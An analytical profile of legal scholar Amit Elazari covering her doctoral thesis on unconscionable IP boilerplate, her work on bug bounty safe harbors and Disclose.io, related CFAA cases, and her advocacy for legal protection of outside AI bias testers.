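# Amit Elazari: Career and Work on Law, Security Research and AI

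## Education, career and doctoral thesis

Amit Elazari, who has also published as Amit Elazari Bar On, is a legal scholar and policy executive who works on computer security law. She trained in Israel and at the University of California, Berkeley. Her academic work is about contracts that companies write and almost nobody reads, including those that determine whether a company will thank or sue a hacker who reports a security flaw. She co-founded Disclose.io, a non-profit project that promotes legal protection for these hackers.

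Elazari earned three degrees in law and business at IDC Herzliya, a private Israeli college that became Reichman University in 2021. She was writing on the subject of her later doctorate by October 2012, when she published a position paper on who owns the work of students at Israel's design schools. At Berkeley she completed a J.S.D., the research doctorate in law, with a dissertation dated fall 2018, *Unconscionability 2.0 and the IP Boilerplate*. Steven Davidoff Solomon chaired the committee, whose other members were Deirdre Mulligan, Chris Hoofnagle, Robert Merges and Molly Shaffer Van Houweling. That year she also co-authored a large study of whether mobile apps comply with the US children's privacy law. According to InfoconDB's *Dr. Amit Elazari*, she also received a grant in 2018 from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for work on private ordering, meaning rules that private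 parties, rather than legislatures or courts, set through contracts and technology.

Elazari's later posts are harder to date because the profiles that list them are undated, and they disagree on her titles. After the doctorate she went to Intel, where InfoconDB and SC Magazine's *Amit Elazari* list her as director of global security policy and RSA Conference's *Dr. Amit Elazari* lists her as head of cybersecurity policy. She then co-founded OpenPolicy, a policy company. While at Intel, she also lectured in the master's program in information and cybersecurity at Berkeley's School of Information. The RSA Conference profile adds a lectureship at "RU, Israel". The initials refer to Reichman University, a name the college took in 2021, so the profile dates from that year or later. It already lists Open Policy alongside Intel.

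### Some terms

In a bug bounty program, an organization invites outsiders to find security flaws in its systems and pays for valid reports. A vulnerability disclosure program is a published channel, with rules, for reporting flaws, with or without payment. Either can include a legal safe harbor, a promise that research done in good faith and within stated limits will not lead to legal action.

Researchers want that promise mainly because of two US statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main anti-hacking law, and liability under it depends on whether a person was authorized to access a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, which include the software inside most devices. The Librarian of Congress reviews exemptions to that ban every three years.

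In October 2018 the Librarian of Congress renewed a DMCA exemption for good-faith security research, but only for research that breaks no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Some federal appeals courts had by then read the CFAA to cover people who merely broke a contract or a workplace policy. Elazari points out that a company's terms could therefore take away the exemption's protection. The Supreme Court rejected the broadest reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

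### Contracts by owners and by non-owners

The thesis is about standard form contracts, which one side writes and the other can only accept or reject. People rarely read them before accepting. Elazari cites a study in which Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that fewer than one in a thousand retail visitors opened the license agreement.

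Many of these contracts now cover intellectual property (IP), including who may copy, resell or take apart a product and who owns what users make with it. Elazari calls them "IP boilerplate", and her complaint is as much about lawmaking as about fairness. Legislators and courts have balanced the interests of owners and the public. For example, fair use lets a critic quote a book, and the first-sale rule lets a buyer resell it. A company's lawyers can undo that balance for millions of people with one paragraph in a contract.

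Earlier scholars had mostly studied software licenses, in which the company owns the program and uses the contract to extend its rights, for instance by forbidding reverse engineering that copyright law would allow. Elazari distinguishes these from contracts in which the drafter starts with no rights in the work. A photo-sharing site has no rights in its users' pictures until its terms of use create some, and the same is true of a university and its students' designs. Elazari calls the first kind adherent-user contracts and the second adherent-creator contracts, after the legal term "adherent" for a party who signs without negotiating.

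A license that bans fair use limits what the public can do with a work. A clause that takes ownership from the maker removes their control and possibly their motive to make more, and it can leave the work with an institution that will never use it. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a social platform's terms usually license other people's posts to the user and the user's own posts to the platform, so each clause has to be classified separately.

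Elazari also thinks the existing remedies fit the second group badly. Copyright misuse, for example, is a defense against an owner who pushes a copyright beyond its limits, which does little for a student who wants ownership back. At least one case in the thesis complicates this view. Around 2,000 US healthcare providers used forms that either banned patients from reviewing them or made patients sign over the copyright in any future review, so that the provider could demand its removal. When a patient sued, a federal court in New York held in 2015 that this attempt to silence patients gave the patient a defense of copyright misuse. The court also held the assignment void on several grounds, including unconscionability. Congress outlawed such clauses in 2016. Elazari takes the case mainly as evidence of delay, since the patient had raised the unconscionability argument five years before the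 statute.

### Why American law left unconscionability aside

Unconscionability is the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term. American courts consider whether the contract was made unfairly (procedural unconscionability), through factors such as unequal bargaining power or surprises in the fine print. They also consider whether the term itself is unfair (substantive unconscionability), which traditionally means that it must shock the conscience. Courts weigh the two on a sliding scale, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

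Many IP scholars had given up on unconscionability as a tool against boilerplate by the early 2000s, although it seems an obvious fit. J. H. Reichman and Jonathan Franklin thought it too tied to consumer protection to protect the public's interest in information. Mark Lemley thought that courts used it too rarely and that it suited IP poorly. Niva Elkin-Koren objected more fundamentally that contract law is concerned with fairness between the parties. A buyer who gives up fair use and pays less for software in return may well have got a fair deal, even though the public loses. Case counts also supported the skeptics. A drafting committee for the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales, found only fourteen clauses that US courts had held unconscionable under the code between 1987 and 1997.

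Elazari replies that the reasoning was circular. Scholars dismissed the doctrine because courts applied it narrowly, and courts, lacking a better version, kept applying it narrowly. This explanation probably overstates law professors' influence on judges.

Her other, more convincing explanation concerns preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state law on the same ground. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a company had spent millions of dollars putting more than 95 million telephone listings on a CD. Copyright does not protect facts such as listings, so the company relied on a license in the box that barred buyers from sharing them over a network. Matthew Zeidenberg put them online anyway. The trial judge held that copyright law preempted the license, so the company, which had itself gathered the listings from some 3,000 phone books, could not use a contract to stop the next person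 from doing the same. The Seventh Circuit reversed in 1996, reasoning that a contract is not equivalent to a copyright because it binds only its parties rather than everyone, so copyright law does not preempt it. Guy Rub later reviewed 288 decisions and found that this had become the dominant view.

In Elazari's view, this leaves a gap, because copyright law leaves the dispute to contract law, and the contract law analysis covers price and bargaining power but not the clause's effect on copyright.

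### The test from Israel

Israel passed a Standard Contracts Law in 1964, one of the first of its kind, but by the end of the 1970s its courts had used it to strike down only one clause. A new law in 1982 covered more than consumer sales and gave courts and a special tribunal wide powers to void or rewrite terms. Courts also changed how they interpreted the law. In a 1992 case about a burial society that restricted what families could put on gravestones, Justice Aharon Barak treated unconscionability as an open standard, to be applied by judges according to what is fair in that type of relationship and which social values are at stake.

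Elazari found one clear case in which an Israeli court applied this approach to IP boilerplate. Jobmaster, a job-listings site, had terms of use that prohibited copying its ads, and a competitor, Alljobs, copied them. In 2010 a district court held the clause invalid because copyright law deliberately leaves facts free for everyone to use. It did not matter that Alljobs was a business with lawyers who understood the terms. The facts are close to those of *ProCD*, but the outcome is the opposite. Elazari uses the case for its method and does not defend the outcome as such. Still, the case is weak support for a comparative argument because it is a single lower-court judgment from a country that has no split between federal copyright law and state contract law.

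"Unconscionability 2.0" is the name Elazari gives to that method once it sits inside the American two-part test. It works like this:

1. On the procedural side, the court considers salience, meaning whether enough customers notice the term and let it affect their choice. If they do, competition will discipline the drafter and the court can mostly stay out. IP clauses in form contracts nearly always fail here.
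2. On the substantive side, the court asks whether the clause serves or defeats the purposes of the relevant IP law. Those purposes include incentives to create, but also an author's moral claim to control the work and the public's interest in using and answering it.
3. The court then combines the two on the sliding scale. A clause that two companies negotiated may stand where the same clause in a mass-market form would fall.

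Elazari thinks one bold US judge could adopt this without new legislation. She would also like a stronger rule that presumes any form-contract clause limiting a statutory IP right is unconscionable unless the drafter justifies it.

### Bezalel and the homework

The thesis opens with Vania Heymann, who directed an interactive video for Bob Dylan's "Like a Rolling Stone" in 2013, at the age of 27. Viewers flip between sixteen channels of simulated television, and the people on every channel lip-sync the song. Heymann had enrolled three years earlier at Bezalel, the art and design academy in Jerusalem, and first became known by putting coursework on YouTube. Under the academy's policy this was an infringement, though Bezalel never enforced the policy against him. As a condition of admission, students signed a form that assigned to Bezalel, without payment, the rights in anything they conceived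 as part of their studies or during them. The form also barred them from showing, publishing or copying the work for seven years after graduation unless the academy's president consented.

Elazari analyzes the student problem mostly through a similar clause from another college, Seminar Hakibbutzim, but the same reasoning applies to both. The procedural part of the argument is fairly easy to make, because applicants could not negotiate or put a price on rights in a film they had not yet made. Shopping around would hardly have helped, since five of the six major Israeli design schools Elazari surveyed in 2012 took full ownership of undergraduates' work.

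On the substantive side, the clause gives students nothing for creating and may discourage them from creating more. It also separates them from their own work, and the publication ban keeps that work from an audience. The public gets very little in return. Elazari knew of only one case in which a school had tried to make money from student work, an auction of jewelry from a final-project exhibition, and the school cancelled it after the students protested. A court applying the test would presumably strike the assignment. Since Israeli judges can also amend a clause, the court might instead narrow it, for example to a right to exhibit student work.

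Elazari concedes that a purely economic analysis could favor universities, because they can be better placed than students to bring a work or an invention to the public. Some universities also claim much less. MIT, for example, claims student work made with significant use of its funds or facilities, and ordinary use of the library does not count. A clause like that would be much harder to judge.

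The incentive argument has a problem that the thesis does not fully resolve. Heymann probably paid little attention to the policy and uploaded the homework anyway. If students do not read boilerplate, it is unlikely to discourage them, at least until a school enforces it. Evidence that a clause is non-salient therefore weakens the claim that it chills creativity. Elazari responds by imagining a student who reads the form and holds back, or one who learns about the clause later and gives up. Both are possible, but she offers no evidence of how common they are. The moral argument does not have this problem, because the clause takes the work from its author whether or not the author has read it.

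### Beyond intellectual property

In part D of the fourth chapter, Elazari applies the test to other fields. Terms of use often prohibit scraping, automated tools and reverse engineering, and these bans affect people who examine a product's security or look for bias in an algorithm. A court applying the test would count security, privacy and free expression among the policies that a clause can defeat. It would enforce a form contract's ban on tinkering only to the extent that the ban is consistent with the Section 1201 exemption for security research. A void clause could not support a claim under the CFAA.

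Elazari would treat some technology in the same way. YouTube's Content ID, which automatically matches uploads against copyrighted material, can block a video that fair use protects even where no contract term forbids it. The effect on the user is the same as that of a perfectly enforced contract clause, and she suggests that courts could presume such a design unconscionable. This is the most speculative part of the thesis, because declaring a design void is a larger step than refusing to enforce a contract term, although courts have ordered companies to change their technology on other grounds.

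### Objections

The thesis ends its argument by addressing objections, the oldest of which is vagueness. Critics say companies cannot plan if a judge may void a clause on public policy grounds. Elazari answers that contract law already uses standards such as good faith, and that Israeli companies did not act as if the uncertainty hurt them. Until 2014, they could submit a form contract to the tribunal for advance approval and receive five years of near immunity, but the tribunal received only thirty such requests between 1996 and 2011.

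That is decent evidence that the doctrine costs businesses little, but also that it did not worry anyone much. Elazari more or less says so when she notes that few people sue and that a company that loses usually gives up only the clause. American claims are also rare compared with the number of people who click "I accept". She cites research showing a revival, but state courts still considered only about 28 unconscionability claims a year from 2002 to 2012, up from fewer than nine a year in the two decades before.

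So the doctrine probably does not protect many consumers. Margaret Jane Radin, whose book on boilerplate the thesis draws on throughout, had already warned that case-by-case litigation is poorly suited to mass contracts. Elazari proposes several changes, including the presumptions, a right to sue over an unconscionable term instead of only raising it in defense, and review at the request of public agencies. These would help, but the broader ones need legislation, so the modest version of the proposal, which needs only a willing judge, does not answer this objection.

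Chicago school economists object that customers get a lower price for giving up rights. Elazari replies that this is true only for terms that customers notice, and that much of the loss falls on people outside the contract, such as those who would have enjoyed a parody that a license forbade. The second reply seems right, and it holds even if customers are informed and careful.

She is less persuasive on the worry that the doctrine will vary from state to state. She expects most claims to reach federal court together with a copyright or patent claim, but federal courts still apply state law to contract questions, so the variation would remain.

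In 2018, Elazari relied heavily on a draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. The draft treated most standard terms as non-salient and so shifted attention to their substance. It met strong opposition, including from consumer advocates who feared it would make boilerplate easier to enforce, and the institute approved a revised text only in 2022. Its definition of a consumer covers people acting for personal or household purposes, which leaves out small businesses.

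Preemption has proved more effective than Elazari expected. She grants that other doctrines could solve some of the same problems as unconscionability, but she thought it unrealistic to hope that courts would abandon the *ProCD* approach. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the contract claims of Genius, a lyrics website, against Google over copied lyrics. Two years later a federal judge in California dismissed claims by X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that scrapes public posts. X did not own its users' posts, and the judge objected that it was using its terms to build a private copyright system. The case closely resembles the adherent-creator problem described in the thesis, but the judge resolved it without relying on unconscionability.

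## Legal terms of bug bounties and the founding of Disclose.io

While writing her thesis, Elazari was also reading the contracts of bug bounty programs. These are form contracts too, but a hacker who accepts a bad one risks a lawsuit or a criminal charge. In a July 2017 article for Tripwire, a security company, she announced a survey of "tens" of bounty terms, which she presented that month at BSidesLV and DEF CON, two hacker conferences in Las Vegas. She followed it with a talk, *Hacking the Law*, at the Enigma security conference in January 2018, and then a paper, *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* (2018), which became a chapter in a 2019 book. In her slides for another 2018 talk, *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, she refers to "hundreds of terms". She doesn't explain in the article or the slides how she chose the programs or classified their terms, so the survey is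 closer to a lawyer's reading of many contracts than to a measurement.

Elazari found that programs usually made clear which systems a hacker could test and how. They seldom addressed legal questions, above all whether the company was authorizing access to those systems, and few included a safe harbor.

In her slides, Elazari cites a study by Aron Laszka and colleagues, who analyzed 77 policies in January 2016 on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for other companies. Only 17 promised not to take legal action against researchers. Elazari calls even these promises partial safe harbors, because a company can promise not to sue without authorizing access.

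Elazari had an example in a dispute from November 2017. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, threatened to sue Kevin Finisterre under the CFAA over flaws he had found while taking part in its bug bounty, as The Parallax reported in *Bug bounties have bugs of their own*. Finisterre went public. DJI's later terms granted "authorized access" under the CFAA and waived claims under the DMCA.

### How an invitation can leave a hacker liable

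Three common terms cause the trouble when they appear together. Suppose that Norvik, an invented maker of home routers, publishes this:

> We invite researchers to test the H4 router and the server that delivers its updates. Researchers must comply with all applicable laws. By submitting a report, you accept our End User License Agreement.

The license is on another page and bans reverse engineering, bypassing the software's protections and trying to access connected networks without authorization. Elazari found a license much like this at AVG, an antivirus company. A researcher buys an H4, breaks the encryption on its software, finds a password in the code and uses it to log in to the update server. The researcher then reports all this to Norvik, as invited.

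1. By sending the report, the researcher accepts a license that forbids the work it describes. Norvik could sue for breach of contract.
2. Breaking the encryption may violate Section 1201, and the 2018 exemption for security research is no help if the researcher has also violated the CFAA.
3. Norvik listed the server as a target but never authorized anyone to enter it. The researcher can argue that an invitation to test implies permission. Norvik can answer that it told researchers to obey the law, and the law forbids unauthorized access.

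The demand to comply with all laws looks harmless, but here the researcher can comply only if Norvik has given permission. A repaired version would read:

> We authorize good-faith testing of the H4 router and its update server under this policy, including for the purposes of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. We will not bring a claim over technical protections bypassed during that testing. If our license agreement conflicts with this policy, this policy prevails. We will not sue you or report you to law enforcement over an accidental, good-faith breach.

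The first sentence gives the missing permission, the second addresses Section 1201, and the third keeps the license from being used against the researcher. The last covers a researcher who strays slightly outside the rules. But if Norvik rents the server from a cloud company, the new clause does not waive that company's claims.

Much of this wording follows the Justice Department's July 2017 framework for disclosure programs. The department suggested that organizations describe compliant research as authorized under the CFAA, take no legal action over accidental violations, and speak up for a researcher if someone else sues. Elazari added coverage of the DMCA and state hacking laws such as California's.

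### From #legalbugbounty to Disclose.io

Elazari wanted every program to use the same terms. Her model was Creative Commons, the non-profit whose ready-made licenses let authors permit copying without hiring a lawyer. On the GitHub page of her #legalbugbounty project, she argued that standard terms would cut drafting costs and save hackers from having to interpret a new contract for every target. A company that refused them would also stand out. This applies the thesis's idea of salience in a new way, since the standard wording is supposed to make hackers notice when a clause is missing.

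The project supplied template language for some difficult cases. One clause gave the bounty terms priority over a company's user agreement. In another, the company promised not to pass a report to a third party until that party had agreed not to take legal action against the researcher.

She also urged hackers to bargain collectively, as workers in other industries do. She told The Parallax in April 2018 that platforms could not force their clients to change terms, but that the best hackers could refuse to work for programs without a safe harbor. By her count, only four bounties then had terms in line with the Justice Department's framework.

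Disclose.io launched on August 2, 2018, as a joint project with Bugcrowd, another large bounty platform. It combined #legalbugbounty with work by Dropbox and an earlier framework by Bugcrowd and the law firm CipherLaw. Bugcrowd (2018) reported that around 18 companies already used suitable language. In a post for the launch, Elazari gave the number as 19 and asked whether the industry should "(endlessly) wait" for legislators to fix the anti-hacking laws.

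Disclose.io's current template makes four commitments, all of which a policy needs to count as a full safe harbor:

- The organization treats research under the policy as authorized under anti-hacking laws.
- It will not bring a claim for bypassing technical protections.
- It waives any terms of use that would get in the way of the research.
- It acknowledges that the research is lawful and in good faith.

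A policy that only promises not to pursue researchers counts as a partial safe harbor. In return, researchers must stay in scope, stop and report if they come across personal data, give the organization time to fix the flaw, and never attempt extortion. The template still tells them to comply with all applicable laws, but only after authorizing the testing.

According to Plushcap's summary of a 2019 company post, Bugcrowd soon made the safe harbor a default for new programs on its platform, and many clients kept it although they could opt out. So the default seems to have driven adoption at least as much as bargaining by hackers did. This fits what Elazari knew about boilerplate, since companies also tend to accept the standard form they are given.

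Disclose.io still lists Elazari as a founding member, along with Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd and Chloé Messdaghi. Volunteers run the project, which is now a Delaware non-profit corporation. It offers a policy generator, a directory of disclosure programs, an archive of legal threats against researchers, and a tool for finding whom to contact about a flaw. Its advocacy in 2025 included a letter urging Congress to renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. In February 2026 it started a blog, *Running With Scissors*, with weekly policy news. The blog reported in July that US agencies and counterparts in Britain, the Netherlands and Japan had issued joint guidance on running disclosure programs, including safe harbor language.

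Adoption has grown well beyond four bounties but is still patchy. In a June 2026 audit that rated 100 US companies on Disclose.io's own scale, Walmart had only a partial safe harbor.

### What bug hunters care about

Elazari's early evidence that hackers wanted these terms was a survey of 414 researchers conducted in 2015 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw. Elazari and seven co-authors later asked bug hunters what attracts them to bounties and what puts them off, in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023).

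The team first asked 56 hunters to list everything that mattered to them, and condensed the answers into 54 factors in four groups. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated each factor on a seven-point scale. The team then interviewed 24 people for an average of 43 minutes each.

They used a Bradley-Terry model, which is based only on which of two factors a person rates higher. They did not average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely". The model gives each factor a score π, and the predicted chance that a hunter ranks factor *j* above factor *k* is π<sub>j</sub> / (π<sub>j</sub> + π<sub>k</sub>). Among reasons for choosing a program, scope scored 0.156 and a legal safe harbor 0.098, so the model predicts that a hunter will rank scope above a safe harbor about 61% of the time (0.156 / 0.254).

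| Group | Factor | Score | Rank in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a program | Legal safe harbor | 0.098 | 5th of 15 |
| Benefits of bounties | Legal safe harbor | 0.118 | 4th of 10 |
| Challenges of bounties | Legal threats | 0.028 | 15th of 16 |

Among the benefits, hunters rated a safe harbor well above reputation but below money, learning and enjoyment. However, only four of the first 56 hunters had thought to list it, and legal threats ranked near the bottom of the challenges, far below slow replies from program managers.

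The interviews help to reconcile these results. Sixteen of the 24 called bounties without a safe harbor risky, and six would not consider one. Four avoided only companies that had sued hunters before. Five did not think a safe harbor essential, and one reason they gave was that all HackerOne programs should have one anyway. People may rarely list a safe harbor among a program's attractions but still miss it if it were absent. The interviewers spent their time on whatever each person cared about most, so these counts do not show how common the views are, but a boycott by only six of 24 people would be weak.

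The sample probably also understates legal fear, because it consists of people who take part in bounties and leaves out anyone whom the law had scared off. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Studies of a wider group find more legal trouble. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) report that half of the respondents to a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists had received at least one legal threat. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) summarize interviews by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas and describe researchers who abandoned projects, kept flaws to themselves or left the field.

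Legal fear seems to be worst among researchers who work without an invitation. The contractual approach is weak here, since better bounty terms do little for these researchers unless the company they are studying has a program.

### What a company cannot promise

A safe harbor covers only the claims of the company that grants it. Disclose.io's template states that it does not bind independent third parties, and modern products rely heavily on other companies' code and servers. The company can offer to tell a court that the researcher followed its rules, which is useful but does not give the researcher immunity.

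A company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors. Authorization protects researchers better, because to convict someone of unauthorized access under the CFAA, prosecutors must prove that the person lacked it. This is the best reason for Elazari's insistence on express permission, although the argument depends on courts accepting that a web page addressed to the public can grant it.

Legislation could bind everyone, and Akgul and colleagues recommend a general safe harbor for good-faith research. But Elazari's impatience with legislators still looks reasonable. *Running With Scissors* estimates that a defense Britain was considering in 2026 would protect about 300 of the country's 69,600 researchers.

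Companies may also have an economic reason to leave out safe harbor language. Elazari said at the launch of Disclose.io that they usually leave it out unintentionally, which suggests that they would add it once somebody pointed out the gap. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) models a firm with one undiscovered flaw. The firm decides how hard to search and what reward to offer outsiders, and it suffers a loss if a hacker finds the flaw first and misuses it. Hackers differ in how much they would gain from misuse, so a large enough reward leads some would-be attackers to report the flaw instead. Adding a safe harbor to the model can leave the firm worse off, although Zhou and Hui identify policies that avoid this.

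This result shows what can happen in a model, not how many real companies lose money on a safe harbor. A firm's payoff also leaves out the hacker's legal risk, Elazari's main concern. But her hope for a "race-to-the-top" between programs assumes that companies profit from better terms. If they sometimes don't, some companies will not adopt those terms, however good the template is.

### The 2022 charging policy

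On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Looking for flaws to extort a device's owner does not count as good faith. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General before charging someone against the section's advice, as Legal News (2022) reported. The department will also decline to prosecute most cases in which someone only exceeded a contract's limits on access, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022).

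The policy gives researchers some of the protection that Elazari had wanted contracts to provide, and it also covers researchers whom no company invited. A federal prosecutor is now unlikely to build a case on Norvik's license. But Norvik can still sue, and the policy does not bind state prosecutors. The department can also replace the policy, as it replaced its 2014 policy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the 2022 policy a "good start" that did not go far enough, The Federal Docket reported in *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022). Since 2022, the case for safe harbor terms has rested more on the risk of lawsuits than on the risk of federal prosecution.

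Hackers helped bring about the change, and Leonard Bailey, a longtime Justice Department cybercrime lawyer, described their role in a 2026 keynote at BSidesLV. Elazari had called on hackers to organize at the same conference in 2017, though her focus was contracts.

### United States v. Sullivan

In October 2016, hackers used stolen credentials to download the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber's storage. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had the hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as research under the company's bug bounty, and Uber paid them $100,000. Nobody told the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating Uber's data security, about the theft. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and of concealing a felony.

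Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement retroactively authorized the access, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, and Judge McKeown wrote in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025) that authorization depends on the circumstances "at the moment of access". The court issued an amended opinion in November 2025, and its model jury instructions now quote the rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

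*A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, warned that good-faith researchers could now face prosecution and asked Congress for a statutory safe harbor. Programs with published terms grant permission before anyone starts, so they don't fit the piece's claim that disclosure programs depend on permission given after access. The worry is more realistic for someone who accidentally finds a flaw at a company with no program, or who tests outside a program's scope. In those cases, the company can promise not to sue, but it cannot retroactively authorize the access.

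The ruling also protects researchers. McKeown reasoned that if companies could change permission retroactively, they could also withdraw it from a hacker who had relied on it the day before.

The decision mostly helps Elazari's argument, because it makes the wording that a company publishes in advance more important. In a footnote, however, the court declined to decide whether a bounty program can give researchers prior authorization under the CFAA at all. Under Disclose.io's template, researchers who are unsure about a test should ask before going further. In the Ninth Circuit, later approval will not authorize what they have already done.

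## Legal protection for people who test AI systems

Outsiders who test algorithms for bias or deception, for example by checking whether a job site shows different vacancies to men and women, have reason to worry about a company's terms, just as security researchers do. In 2018 Elazari proposed extending the bug bounty to them. Writing in Vice as Elazari Bar On, she called this an "algorithmic bug bounty". That August she gave a talk, *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty* (2018), at HotSec, a security workshop in Baltimore.

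Outside auditors usually cannot see a company's code, so they have to work out what an algorithm does from its results. Some scrape a site, collecting its pages automatically, and others set up test accounts that differ in one trait, such as race or sex. Terms of use often forbid both, so an auditor in 2018 risked a claim for breach of contract and, in some courts, a charge under the CFAA. Elazari pointed to a case in Washington, D.C., in which four academics wanted to test housing and job sites for discrimination, partly with invented profiles. One of them, Christo Wilson, was writing a paper on auditing with her. In 2020 the court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking such terms was not a crime under the CFAA, but the sites could still sue for breach of contract.

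### Bounties for bias

A company with an algorithmic bug bounty would give auditors permission to test its systems and pay them for evidence of bias or deception. Ordinary users could report problems too. Platforms like HackerOne would eventually run programs for smaller companies.

Elazari expected this to take years. Nobody had written standards for such programs, and a "bias bug" did not yet cost a company as much as a large data breach. She suggested that companies start without payments or with a few invited researchers.

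Time alone may not make bias as expensive for companies as security flaws are. A security flaw usually threatens the company as well as its customers, so the company wants to hear about it. Many algorithmic harms come from choices that benefit the company. Suppose a lender's software charges more to people who are unlikely to shop around, and most of them belong to one ethnic group. The software is working as designed, and the lender has little reason to pay someone for reporting the problem. Elazari hoped for a market "free from capture", but whoever pays the bounty normally decides what auditors may examine. She accepted that laws would have to change before bias became expensive, so her bounty depends on regulation and can't replace it.

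Twitter ran the first well-known bias bounty at DEF CON in August 2021. Its staff had found that its image-cropping algorithm slightly favored white faces over Black ones. Twitter published the algorithm's code and offered prizes of up to $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the algorithm preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Entrants ran little legal risk because Twitter had given them the code. But Twitter had already begun to retire the automatic crop, so the contest did not test whether a company would pay to learn about a bias it profited from. Twitter laid off most of the team behind the contest in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

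In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful AI, published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, in which Josh Kenway and colleagues asked how far the security industry's experience with bounties applies to harms caused by AI. They thought bounties could help expose these harms, but that a harm with social causes is harder to define and fix than a security flaw. Morgan Reed, president of the trade group ACT | The App Association, made a related point at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). Reed said that a hacker either gets full control of a machine or doesn't, whereas people from different cultures may disagree about whether an answer is biased.

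### The petition for an exemption

Bounties protect only the people a company invites. The Section 1201 rulemaking, which had already produced an exemption for security research, seemed to offer a way to protect everyone else. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers get around access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Weiss proposed no legal wording and did not attend the hearing, so other organizations did most of the arguing. Elazari's company was among them, along with HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, which Harley Geiger founded and coordinates.

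Elazari signed the comment by OpenPolicy (2023), dated December 22, 2023. She wanted the exemption to cover research on every kind of AI system, and on other harmful or unintended outputs as well as bias. She conceded that the security exemption already covered much of this work, but worried that uncertainty about the rest would discourage researchers.

Her draft text had two weaknesses. First, it required researchers to work on a device they had lawfully acquired or with the permission of whoever ran the system. Yet her comment stressed the value of testing without a company's consent, and the best-known AI models ran on their developers' own servers. Second, it dropped the word "solely" from the first paragraph's condition that circumvention be "solely" for good-faith research, but kept it in the definition of such research further down. She suggested dropping or clarifying the word because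 people often do this research for money. The text offered no defense under other laws, including the CFAA.

The main opposition came from the Joint Creators, a coalition of trade associations for film studios, record labels, video game makers and news publishers. They objected that supporters had not identified the technical locks on AI models or shown that bias research required breaking any. They argued that the real obstacle was terms of use, which the rulemaking could not change. They also thought it was too early for an exemption while Congress and federal agencies were still working on AI rules. The groups that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that the broad version would cover disc players with AI features.

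Two days before the hearing, the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote that the security exemption might not cover research on non-security harms, and that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs should be exempt too. Senator Mark Warner also expressed support in a May 2024 letter that stressed the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness.

### The hearing of April 17, 2024

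Nine people testified online. Elazari began by arguing for a broad exemption. She said auditors had well-documented methods for finding bias, but a company could stop them by combining its terms of use with its technical ability to suspend accounts. She noted that the government's definitions of AI went well beyond generative systems.

Brandy Karl, a lawyer at the Copyright Office, asked Elazari how the word "solely" in the exemption would deter people who study AI, since the Office had found no evidence in the previous rulemaking that it deterred security researchers. Elazari answered that a researcher might also earn money from the work, as she had when she won a bounty for reporting misuse of data. Others worked for testing companies or held grants. She added that the exemption would be valuable even with the word in it.

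Geiger, who supported her, then weakened her point. As he recalled, the Office had already said that publishing a paper or doing the research as a job did not break the condition, and the Hacking Policy Council had kept the word for that reason. Elazari had described plausible situations but named no researcher whom the word had stopped.

Karl also asked whether the Office should wait three years, since it was still studying AI and copyright. Elazari said it should not. She argued that whether copyright protects AI was an open question, but the value of outside testing was well established, and President Biden's executive order on AI had endorsed it. This is a good policy answer, but the statute requires evidence that the ban on circumvention is likely to hinder lawful uses in the next three years, and Elazari left Geiger to address that requirement.

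When Karl asked whether the industry could solve the problem through voluntary agreements, Elazari drew on her experience as a co-founder of Disclose.io. She said companies had not broadly adopted the project's safe harbor terms, even though federal agencies promoted them, and called it "very much unrealistic" to expect private consent for AI testing. OpenPolicy's comment had said that thousands of programs used the terms, but by her account that was not enough. She later added that company programs admit only a select few testers, although finding bias takes people from many backgrounds.

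Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, said researchers in his lab had considered testing an AI company's systems but worried about liability for breaking its terms. They emailed the company and got no reply. Steven Englund, for the Joint Creators, responded with the most damaging argument, that if fear of breaking a service's terms was stopping projects, the Office could not help because it cannot release anyone from a contract. He had also searched an open letter signed by more than 350 people and found no mention of Section 1201. Longpre replied that the letter did mention fear of legal reprisal and had no need to list statutes.

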